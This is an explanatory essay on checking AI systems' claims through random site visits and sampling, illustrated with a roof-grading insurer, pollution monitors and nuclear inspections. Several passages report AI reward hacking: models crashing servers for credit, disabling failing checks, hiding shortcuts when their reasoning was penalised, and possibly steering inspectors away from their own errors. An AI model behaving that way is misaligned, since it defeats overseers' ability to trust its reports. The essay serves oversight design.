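The EPA agreed to stop publishing the calendar and to share it only with state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories. That should help with factories but not with local governments, which still know the dates. Anyone who sees a technician collect a filter can also work out the rest of a strict six-day cycle. The agency also promised to compare monitor readings regularly with satellite and similar data, which looks more useful because it would reveal a gap regardless of who caused it.

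Monitors can also lose their independence. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* describes a reform in China that put an assigned firm in charge of each city's monitoring stations, to keep local officials from interfering. Satellite readings of pollution dropped at first and then stayed flat, while the levels the stations reported kept falling. Satellites are much less precise, but the gap is a reason not to validate a check once and then trust it for years.

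### Which of this applies to AI systems

The factories and village officials had money at stake. An AI system's false claims can have several causes, and the effect of checking depends on the cause.

Some models make mistakes at much the same rate whether or not anyone plans a visit. For example, a model may confuse shadows with intact shingles. Its record is a fair guide to its future accuracy as long as the model and the type of roof it assesses stay the same. Penalties are pointless here, but visits are useful for measuring the error rate and finding the damage.

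Training can create something closer to a motive. Suppose a developer trains a model by giving it 1 point when a reviewer accepts its report of "sound", nothing when it admits that the image didn't load, and minus 9 when a check proves the claim false. These are the same numbers as in the roofer's case, so training will favour false claims if checks catch fewer than 10% of them. Training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more common even if the model fears nothing. This adaptation stops when training does, so fining the developer won't change a model whose weights are fixed unless the developer retrains or replaces it.

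Models find gaps between what a check measures and what its designers wanted. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched records of the centre's own tests in late 2025. In one set of cybersecurity tasks, models were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but some crashed the server instead and still got credit. At least 4.8% of the records contained a success of this kind. In at least 0.2% of records from a set of coding tasks, models disabled the checks that their code was failing. These records came from tests, but a training process with the same gaps would reward the same tricks.

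A penalty can also teach a model to hide what it does. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the training by the model's reasoning would have thought it a great success. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

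That result is about punishing an admission, so it isn't evidence against site visits. An inspector looks at the shingles themselves, and the wording of the file can't change their condition. The result does suggest penalizing only claims that a visit has proved false, and never an honest admission such as "I couldn't see the rear slope".

A model might also learn, like the audit firms in Gujarat, to be accurate only where checks happen. If inspectors always visit houses near the insurer's office and the developer trains on their findings, the model could in principle learn to be accurate about those streets and less accurate elsewhere. It can't do that if the insurer chooses the houses at random after the reports are in.

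The economics apply directly when a person feeds the model false evidence. The roofer who submits last week's photograph is the one who gains, so the roofer has to bear the penalty. The model's accuracy on honest photographs is little evidence of how well it will do against someone trying to fool it.

Fast feedback makes it easier for the reporting party to adapt to the checks. The inspectors general at the EPA recount that Texas gave one company air-monitor readings every five minutes, and that, according to a news report, the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions and keep the readings down. An AI system that accepts or rejects photographs within seconds similarly lets a dishonest roofer keep trying until one passes. The insurer could limit the number of attempts, and should certainly keep the rejected photographs, because five different photographs of one finished job are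 a good reason to send someone to inspect it.

### Paying reporters to agree

Since visits are expensive, reviewers could instead collect two reports on each site and reward the reporters when they agree. Researchers call such schemes *peer prediction*, and many are much more elaborate than paying for a match. The hope is that two independent reporters will find it easiest to agree on the truth.

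Passing a check is often easier than doing the inspection it is meant to encourage. Suppose two people report on the same roof, and each can either climb up or glance at the aerial photograph. Climbers are right 95% of the time and photo-readers 80%, and climbing takes effort worth $15. Two climbers make separate mistakes, so they agree about 90% of the time, while two people reading the same photograph always agree. If they received a $200 bonus for agreeing, they would therefore earn more by staying on the ground.

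The insurer could also spot-check roofs and pay the $200 to whoever matches the inspector. If unchecked reports earn a flat fee, climbing becomes worthwhile once the insurer checks half of the roofs. If unchecked reports earn the agreement bonus instead, the insurer has to check about 69% before two climbers do better than two photo-readers, so the bonus makes honest reporting more expensive to enforce.

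In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that, under conditions they consider very natural, plain spot checks need less ground truth than spot checks combined with any of the general-purpose peer-prediction schemes they knew of. The result concerns reporters who can coordinate on something that takes less effort to learn than the truth. It implies that rewarding agreement is a poor substitute for checking, not that second opinions are useless.

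Two AI models that read the same photograph are in much the same position as the two people on the ground. If a developer trained them to agree, they could both learn to say that the roof under the oak is sound.

### Choosing the sites after the claims are in

An insurer can use a random sample to correct totals despite a lot of dishonesty, if the AI system files all 10,000 claims before the insurer secretly draws the 400 addresses to inspect. Nobody could have treated those 400 differently when writing the reports, so the correction holds for that batch even if some claims were deliberate lies. It fails if a roofer hears about a visit in time to fix the roof. It also may not hold for the next batch, because by then everybody has seen what the inspectors look for.

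An insurer can measure how much roofers adapt to inspections. It could pick two random groups of 200 from the repairs due next month, inspect both, and warn the roofers in only one group beforehand. Suppose the inspectors find faults in 6 of the announced jobs (3%) and 24 of the unannounced ones (12%). The difference is 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 4 to 14. Only the 12% is a fair estimate of the fault rate in jobs that nobody inspected.

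## How many visits are needed and where to send them

How well a random sample can replace visiting every site depends on how rare the faults are. Two groups of 200 visits are enough to show that about 12% of roofing jobs visited unannounced have faults. They would be nearly useless for detecting a fault that occurs in one job in 1,000, because all 400 visits together would find no instance of it about two times in three.

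### The chance of finding at least one

Suppose a share *p* of sites have a fault and a visit always reveals it. A visit to a randomly chosen site finds nothing with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such visits all find nothing with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To have a 95% chance of visiting at least one faulty site, a reviewer needs to visit 59 randomly chosen sites if 5% of sites have the fault, 299 if 1% do, and 2,995 if 0.1% do. A fault that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many visits.

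This formula treats the supply of sites as endless, but the insurer has 10,000 roofs and won't inspect the same one twice. Suppose *d* of the *N* roofs are faulty. If the insurer visits *n* of them, each faulty roof escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and all *d* escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Call the acceptable chance of missing them all β. Solving for *n* gives:

*n* ≈ *N* × (1 − β^(1/*d*))

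| Faulty roofs among 10,000 | Visits needed, endless supply | Visits needed, 10,000 roofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 299 | 296 |
| 20 | 1,497 | 1,392 |
| 10 | 2,995 | 2,589 |
| 2 | 14,978 | 7,764 |
| 1 | 29,956 | 9,500 |

The insurer would need about 1,400 visits to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of twenty forged reports, and about 2,590 if only ten were forged. If only one were forged, it would have to visit nearly every roof for the same chance of catching it.

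Finding every fault also takes far more visits than finding one. If ten roofs were faulty, 2,589 visits would find two or three of them on average. To be 95% sure of finding all ten, the insurer would have to visit about 9,950 roofs. Sampling can expose a false claim that there are no faults, but a sample of 2,589 would probably miss any particular faulty roof, such as that of the family under the oak.

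### Starting from the loss that matters

Nuclear inspectors use the second formula. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards manual, IAEA (1982), starts from the amount of missing material that inspectors must be able to detect, and works back to a number of faulty items. In one example, a fuel plant holds 12,000 items with about 20 kilograms of uranium each, and inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing that 1,500 kilograms have gone. A thief would tamper with as few items as possible, which means emptying 75 of them. The formula then calls for 470 inspections. (An exact calculation would save at most three inspections in any realistic case, according to Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.)

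The same plant has another 47,760 items of about 5 kilograms each, which need only 475 inspections. Although this group has four times as many items, the thief would have to empty four times as many of them to steal the same amount.

Splitting the theft between the two stores doesn't help the thief. If two-fifths of the 1,500 kilograms comes from the first store and the rest from the second, the chance of missing the theft is β^(2/5) at the first and β^(3/5) at the second. The chance of missing both thefts is the product, β, which is 5%.

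An insurer could likewise start by deciding how large a hidden loss it could tolerate. If it could absorb $2 million and each bad roof costs $20,000, it needs to detect 100 bad roofs, which takes about 300 visits. Honest mistakes aren't made to reach a total, and they can be spread across any number of roofs. But to do the calculation, the insurer has to specify what it is looking for before it pays for any visits.

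A sample can include only sites on the list, so a roof that the AI system left out of its files has no chance of being visited, however large the sample is. Baker describes a similar problem in nuclear inspections, where early inspectors missed secret facilities.

### What a clean sample shows

If all *n* visits find sound roofs, there may still be faults elsewhere, but the result limits how common they can be. With a fault rate of *p*, the probability of finding no faults in *n* visits is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

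Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples larger than 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate much above 3%, but not a lower one.

For the insurer, 400 clean visits would put the upper limit at 0.75%, so as many as 75 of the 10,000 roofs could still be bad. A single fault in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or nearly 1.2%. NAPPO, the North American plant-health organisation, likewise advises that sampling a shipment can never prove a pest is absent, only that infestation is below some level, with a known degree of confidence.

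The acceptable level should depend on the stakes. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* describes how Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States sets different limits for different classes of nuclear material. A clean sample must show with 95% confidence that at least 97% of items are good for the most sensitive class, and at least 90% for the least sensitive. In a large store, these standards require 99 and 29 measurements, whether the store holds 15,000 items or ten million. Sampling saves little work in small portfolios, though. In a store of 100 of the most sensitive items, the laboratory has to measure 63.

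Los Alamos also combines sampling with seals. Staff confirm that sealed items are present and their seals are intact, and they draw the sample for fresh measurements from the unsealed items.

### Dividing the visits between groups

The insurer's sample of 400 happened to include 32 flagged roofs and 368 passed ones. It could instead fix the numbers in advance, choosing at random within each group. The standard rule, which SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* gives in its documentation for survey software, makes the visits to each group proportional to:

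size of the group × spread within the group ÷ √(cost per visit)

Larger groups get more visits because they contribute more to the total. Spread is the standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no fault is √(*q* × (1 − *q*)), where *q* is the share of the group with the fault. It is largest when half the roofs are damaged and zero when they are all alike, in which case one visit is enough. If visits to a group cost four times as much, the group gets half as many.

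In the earlier sample, inspectors found damage on 87.5% of the flagged roofs and 5.4% of the passed ones, which gives standard deviations of about 0.33 and 0.23. Multiplying these by the 800 flagged and 9,200 passed roofs gives 265 and 2,086. In proportion to those numbers, and if every visit costs the same, about 45 of the 400 visits should go to flagged roofs and 355 to passed ones.

Most of the insurer's uncertainty about the total comes from the 9,200 passed roofs, where even a small error rate adds up to a lot of houses. The insurer already has a good idea of what it will find on the flagged roofs.

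Small changes in how visits are split between flagged and passed roofs hardly affect the standard error. Sending 45 visits to flagged roofs instead of 32 reduces it by less than 1%. But sending 300 visits to flagged roofs and 100 to passed ones raises it from about 1.2 percentage points to 2.1.

With no visits to passed roofs, there is no standard error to calculate, because visits to flagged roofs, however many, never measure missed faults.

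If inspectors visit only flagged roofs, every mistake they find is a false alarm, and a developer who retrains the system on those findings could teach it to flag fewer roofs. The flags would then look more accurate every year while the number of missed faults grew.

A weakness of the rule is that it requires an estimate of the spread before anyone has made the visits. If an earlier sample of a group had no errors, the estimated spread is zero and the rule assigns that group no more visits. Guidelines for map-makers avoid this by recommending a minimum sample for each class, according to *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026).

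### Looking next to the flagged sites

Map-makers can improve on sampling from two groups by adding another near the edge of whatever the map shows, where mistakes are most likely. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) did this for land planted with tree crops. Such land is rare, so most of a plain random sample would fall far from it. The researchers sampled the areas surrounding mapped tree crops as a separate "buffer" group because they expected to find most of the missed plantations there.

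An insurer could likewise make a separate group of passed roofs next door to flagged ones, since the same gust probably hit both. Suppose there are 1,000 of these roofs and they account for 300 of the 500 missed faults. The allocation rule would then assign 53 visits to flagged roofs, 92 to their passed neighbours and 255 to the other passed roofs. The standard error would fall to just under 1 percentage point. Reaching that precision with only two groups would take about 560 visits instead of 400.

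If the guess about neighbours is wrong, the insurer loses only the savings. The estimate is still unbiased, because inspectors visit the other 8,200 roofs too.

### Visiting where the model is unsure

An AI system may be able to predict where it is likely to be wrong. *Active statistical inference* uses these predictions to give each site its own chance of a visit, with a higher chance where the expected error is larger. The correction used for satellite maps still works, as long as reviewers weight each visited site by the inverse of its chance of selection.

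*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proves that the best probability of visiting a site is proportional to the typical size of the model's error there. In its experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, the method needed up to about 80% fewer labels than a traditional survey. Part of that reduction comes from using the model's predictions, which play no part in a traditional survey, rather than from choosing carefully what to label.

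Nobody knows the size of the errors in advance, so the method relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which can be badly wrong. The method is still right on average over many samples, but the insurer draws only one, and the result from that sample can be far off. Suppose the system is very confident about the roof under the oak and gives it a 1-in-1,000 chance of a visit. If an inspector goes there and finds damage, that roof counts as 1,000 roofs and adds 10 percentage points to the estimated damage across the portfolio. If no inspector goes, which is far more likely, the estimate comes out slightly too low.

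Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show that this happens with real data. They trained a model on a small part of a survey taken after the 2020 American election, so its estimates of its own uncertainty were poor. Choosing people by those estimates gave noisier results than choosing them at random. Using language models' stated confidence to choose which texts people would label caused similar trouble, because the models are often overconfident.

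The remedy is to choose some visits at random, without using the model. If half of the 400 visits are random, every roof has at least a 2% chance of being visited, so no single roof can count as more than 50 roofs. Zrnic and Candès use half as their default when they have no earlier data to tune the mix. Li and colleagues use an initial batch of labels to measure how good the model's uncertainty is, then move towards random sampling if it is poor. They prove that with enough data this does no worse than either method alone, though the result depends on a setting that users can choose badly. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, use the model's noisy uncertainty scores to learn the whole rule for choosing sites.

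All these methods are designed to estimate a total precisely, not to find the most faults. An insurer that wants to repair roofs should send people where damage is likely, rather than where the model is uncertain.

### Visits that no model chooses

Even a well-tuned system for choosing which sites to visit should pick some at random. A model's uncertainty estimates come from the same photographs as its answers, so if leaves hide the damage, they may well hide any reason to doubt the answer too.

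The random visits also test whether the model's flags are a good way to choose which roofs to visit. Among 200 randomly chosen roofs, the insurer can compare those the model flagged as doubtful with those it rated safe. If missed faults are equally common in both groups, the insurer should stop using the flags to choose visits.

Whoever draws the random sites should be independent of the AI system and its developer. A system that chooses where inspectors go could steer them away from its mistakes, either because of a flaw in its training or because someone benefits. Drawing the sites independently requires only a spreadsheet and a random number generator, so it is one of the easiest safeguards to adopt.

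Developers could still share the cost. Lu and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a satellite map also publish a random set of ground-truth points that were kept out of the training data, so that every user can make corrections. A company selling a roof-grading system to twenty insurers could pay an independent inspector to collect one such sample for all of them, although each insurer would need to check that the sample included roofs like those it insures.

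### Saving on travel

Visiting 400 addresses chosen at random can take 400 separate drives, so inspectors can instead choose 40 streets at random and visit ten houses on each. Large mapping projects often use a similar method, dividing the land into broad types and then choosing clusters of sites at random within each type.

Houses on one street tend to be alike, so the tenth visit adds less than the first. Survey statisticians measure this with a number, ρ, that runs from 0 if neighbours are no more alike than strangers to 1 if they are identical. With *m* visits in each cluster, the variance grows by a factor of:

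1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.1, ten visits per street give a factor of 1.9, so 400 clustered visits are worth about 210 scattered ones. Clustering is still the better choice if it saves enough money. Suppose a scattered visit costs $300 and a clustered one $120. A budget of $120,000 then buys either 400 scattered visits or 1,000 clustered ones, which are worth about 526 scattered visits. If ρ is 0.3, the 1,000 clustered visits are worth only about 270 scattered ones, and the insurer should pay for the extra driving to scatter the visits.

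The corrected estimate depends on how alike the system's *errors* are on a street, which may not match how alike the roofs are. For example, one blurred photograph could spoil the grades for a whole block. Clustering visits also gives people warning, because a roofer with three jobs on one street will hear about the inspector after the first visit. Similarly, food outlets in Las Vegas did better when an inspector had already been elsewhere in the building.

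### After something changes

A hailstorm or a new version of the model makes the old findings unreliable. The insurer doesn't always have to repeat the whole exercise, because a large deterioration takes few visits to detect. If the share of passed roofs with damage rose from 5.4% to 20%, about 60 new visits would give a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically clear difference. If the share doubled to 10.8%, the insurer would need about 400 visits.

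By making eight visits a week, or about 400 a year, the insurer has recent findings whenever something happens. It can then send a concentrated batch of visits to the district that the hail hit. But eight visits a week are too few to catch a modest decline quickly. If missed faults doubled after a new model arrived, the insurer would take a year to notice, so it should first try the model on roofs that inspectors have already visited.

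### Using a debate to choose what to check

The visits described so far cover whole sites, but some claims are too large to check that way, such as an AI system's count of the trees in a forest. AI safety researchers have proposed a method called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. Its most useful feature for physical claims may be that it can narrow a large disagreement to something one person can go and look at.

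Suppose two AI systems count the standing trees in a forest of 1,024 plots. One reports 50,000 and the other 46,000. A reviewer asks both for separate totals for the eastern and western halves. Since the overall totals differ, the totals for at least one half must differ too. The reviewer picks a half where they differ, splits it in two and repeats the process. After ten rounds, the reviewer has found a single plot on which the systems disagree, and an inspector can count its trees in an afternoon.

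The inspector has then shown that at least one system gave a false count for that plot. This doesn't prove that the other system's total is right, because it may be wrong about plots that were never discussed. The hope is that if systems are penalised heavily whenever a visit proves them wrong, training will favour the one that can defend every part of its claim. A system that reports trees that don't exist has to assign them to particular plots, and an opponent that has accurate data on the forest can keep questioning it until those plots are found.

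That requires at least one system to have evidence of the error. If both have only images of the leaves above the insurer's damaged roof, both will report that the roof is sound and there will be no debate.

The dispute must also come down to something an inspector can observe. Tree counts work well because the total is the sum of the counts for each part. The claim "this factory is safe" is harder to split up, and a system could persuade the reviewer to check a fact that doesn't settle it. An ordinary debate depends entirely on the assumption that an argument is true if it convinces the judge. A visit makes the result depend less on that assumption because the inspector's count decides the last step, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the inspector was given the right question.

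In the experiment on AI-written research reports, specialists judged far better once an AI agent had to point to an error and supply evidence. That is somewhat encouraging, but those disputes were about documents, and the specialists settled them without visiting a site. An insurer that tried debate would still need to visit a random sample of the roofs on which the two systems agree, because debate won't expose errors that both systems make.

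### When a visit pays for itself

Suppose a visit costs $300 and could avert a $20,000 loss. The visit pays for itself, on average, if its chance of averting the loss is more than 300 ÷ 20,000, or 1.5%.

That chance is smaller than the chance of a fault. The roof has to be damaged, the inspector has to notice, and the damage has to be the kind that would cause the loss if left unrepaired. Suppose inspectors notice 90% of damage, and one damaged roof in ten would lead to a $20,000 loss without repair. For a flagged roof, the chance is then 0.875 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7.9%, so a visit averts $1,575 of losses on average.

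The table applies this to the insurer's three groups and also lists how many visits each group should get for the most precise estimate of total damage.

| Group | Share damaged | Average loss averted per visit | Visits out of 400 for the best estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 flagged roofs | 87.5% | $1,575 | 53 |
| 1,000 passed roofs next to flagged ones | 30% | $540 | 92 |
| 8,200 other passed roofs | 2.4% | $44 | 255 |

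The last two columns show nearly opposite ways to allocate visits. To prevent leaks, an insurer should visit all the flagged roofs and their neighbours and skip the rest, but to learn how often its system fails, it should send most of its visits to the rest. Both goals are reasonable, but problems arise when an insurer pays for visits meant to prevent leaks and assumes they measure how often its system fails.

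The $44 figure also understates the value of a random visit because it counts only the loss averted at that house, while the finding is also evidence about thousands of similar roofs. In the earlier example, 400 visits cost $120,000 and showed that about 1,200 roofs were damaged instead of 800. An insurer that learned this could change its reserves or its software. The visits have this extra value only if their results could change what the insurer does.

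The rule can also set the date of the next visit. Suppose 0.5% of sound roofs each year develop a fault that a visit would catch in time to avert the $20,000 loss. The chance that a roof has such a fault passes 1.5% a little over three years after its last inspection. A bad storm could raise the chance that much in an afternoon.

### Where the cost rule fails

The rule treats a loss as a sum of money that somebody can later pay. That works for a stained ceiling, but not for a death in a house fire or the logging of an old forest. Putting a very large number on these losses mostly hides the judgment about how much they matter. The rule also treats each site separately. If one flaw in a model affects every site at once, an insurer that could pay for any one of the losses might go bankrupt covering them all.

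The calculation also needs a fault rate, and there may be no good estimate for rare faults. Suppose 300 visits have found no dangerous wiring and each case would cost $100,000, so that a visit is worth its cost if the fault rate is above 0.3%. The upper limit from this clean sample is 1%, which is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, not the most likely one. A cautious reviewer might use that limit and conclude that inspectors should visit every house, even though the actual rate could be below 0.3%.

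Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such caution can backfire when the figure is used in a later decision. A supposedly neutral starting assumption doesn't solve the problem, because there are several to choose from. Assuming beforehand that every fault rate is equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.33% after 300 clean visits, which makes the visits worth their cost. Another standard neutral assumption gives 0.17%, which is too low to justify them. Winkler and colleagues recommend using everything already known about the fault instead. If about one in 2,000 similar houses elsewhere has had dangerous wiring, that rate is probably a much better starting point than either neutral assumption.

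The rule's last weakness is that inspectors miss some faults. If a visit catches only half of them, the insurer needs 5,177 visits instead of 2,589 for a 95% chance of catching one of ten bad roofs. If a visit catches only a fifth, visiting all 10,000 roofs would still leave about an 11% chance of finding none of the bad ones. More visits won't reveal rot under good shingles unless inspectors lift the shingles.

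Nuclear inspectors handle this by using different tests for different faults. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, describes using quick, crude tests on many items and slow, sensitive ones on a few. This works because a thief who takes less from each container has to tamper with more of them, so a smaller sample is enough to catch one. A thief who empties whole containers needs only 75 to take 1,500 kilograms from the plant with 12,000 items. Inspectors have to check 470 containers for a 95% chance of finding an empty one, but they can do this just by tipping each container. A thief who takes a tenth from each container has to tamper with 750. The crude test would miss this, but inspectors need precise measurements of only 48 containers for the same chance of detection.

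The risk of inspection can deter a thief but has no effect on roof damage, so a rare fault that is hard to detect remains expensive to find. But an insurer could photograph every roof, send someone up a ladder at 400 of them, and lift the shingles at 40 of those. If lifting the shingles revealed rot that the people on ladders had missed, the insurer would know that the ladder inspections had underestimated the damage.
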